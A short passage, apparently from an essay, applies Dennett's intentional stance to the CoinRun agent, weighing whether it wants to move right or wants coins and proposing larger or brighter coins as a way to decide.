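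Two observers of the CoinRun agent could disagree in the same way. One says that it wants to go right and touches coins by accident, while the other says that it wants coins but rarely notices them. Making the coins larger or brighter would help decide between these interpretations. If the agent still ran past them, the second observer would have to invent further reasons why it hadn't noticed them, and Dennett counts the need for increasingly far-fetched additions as a reason to reject an interpretation.
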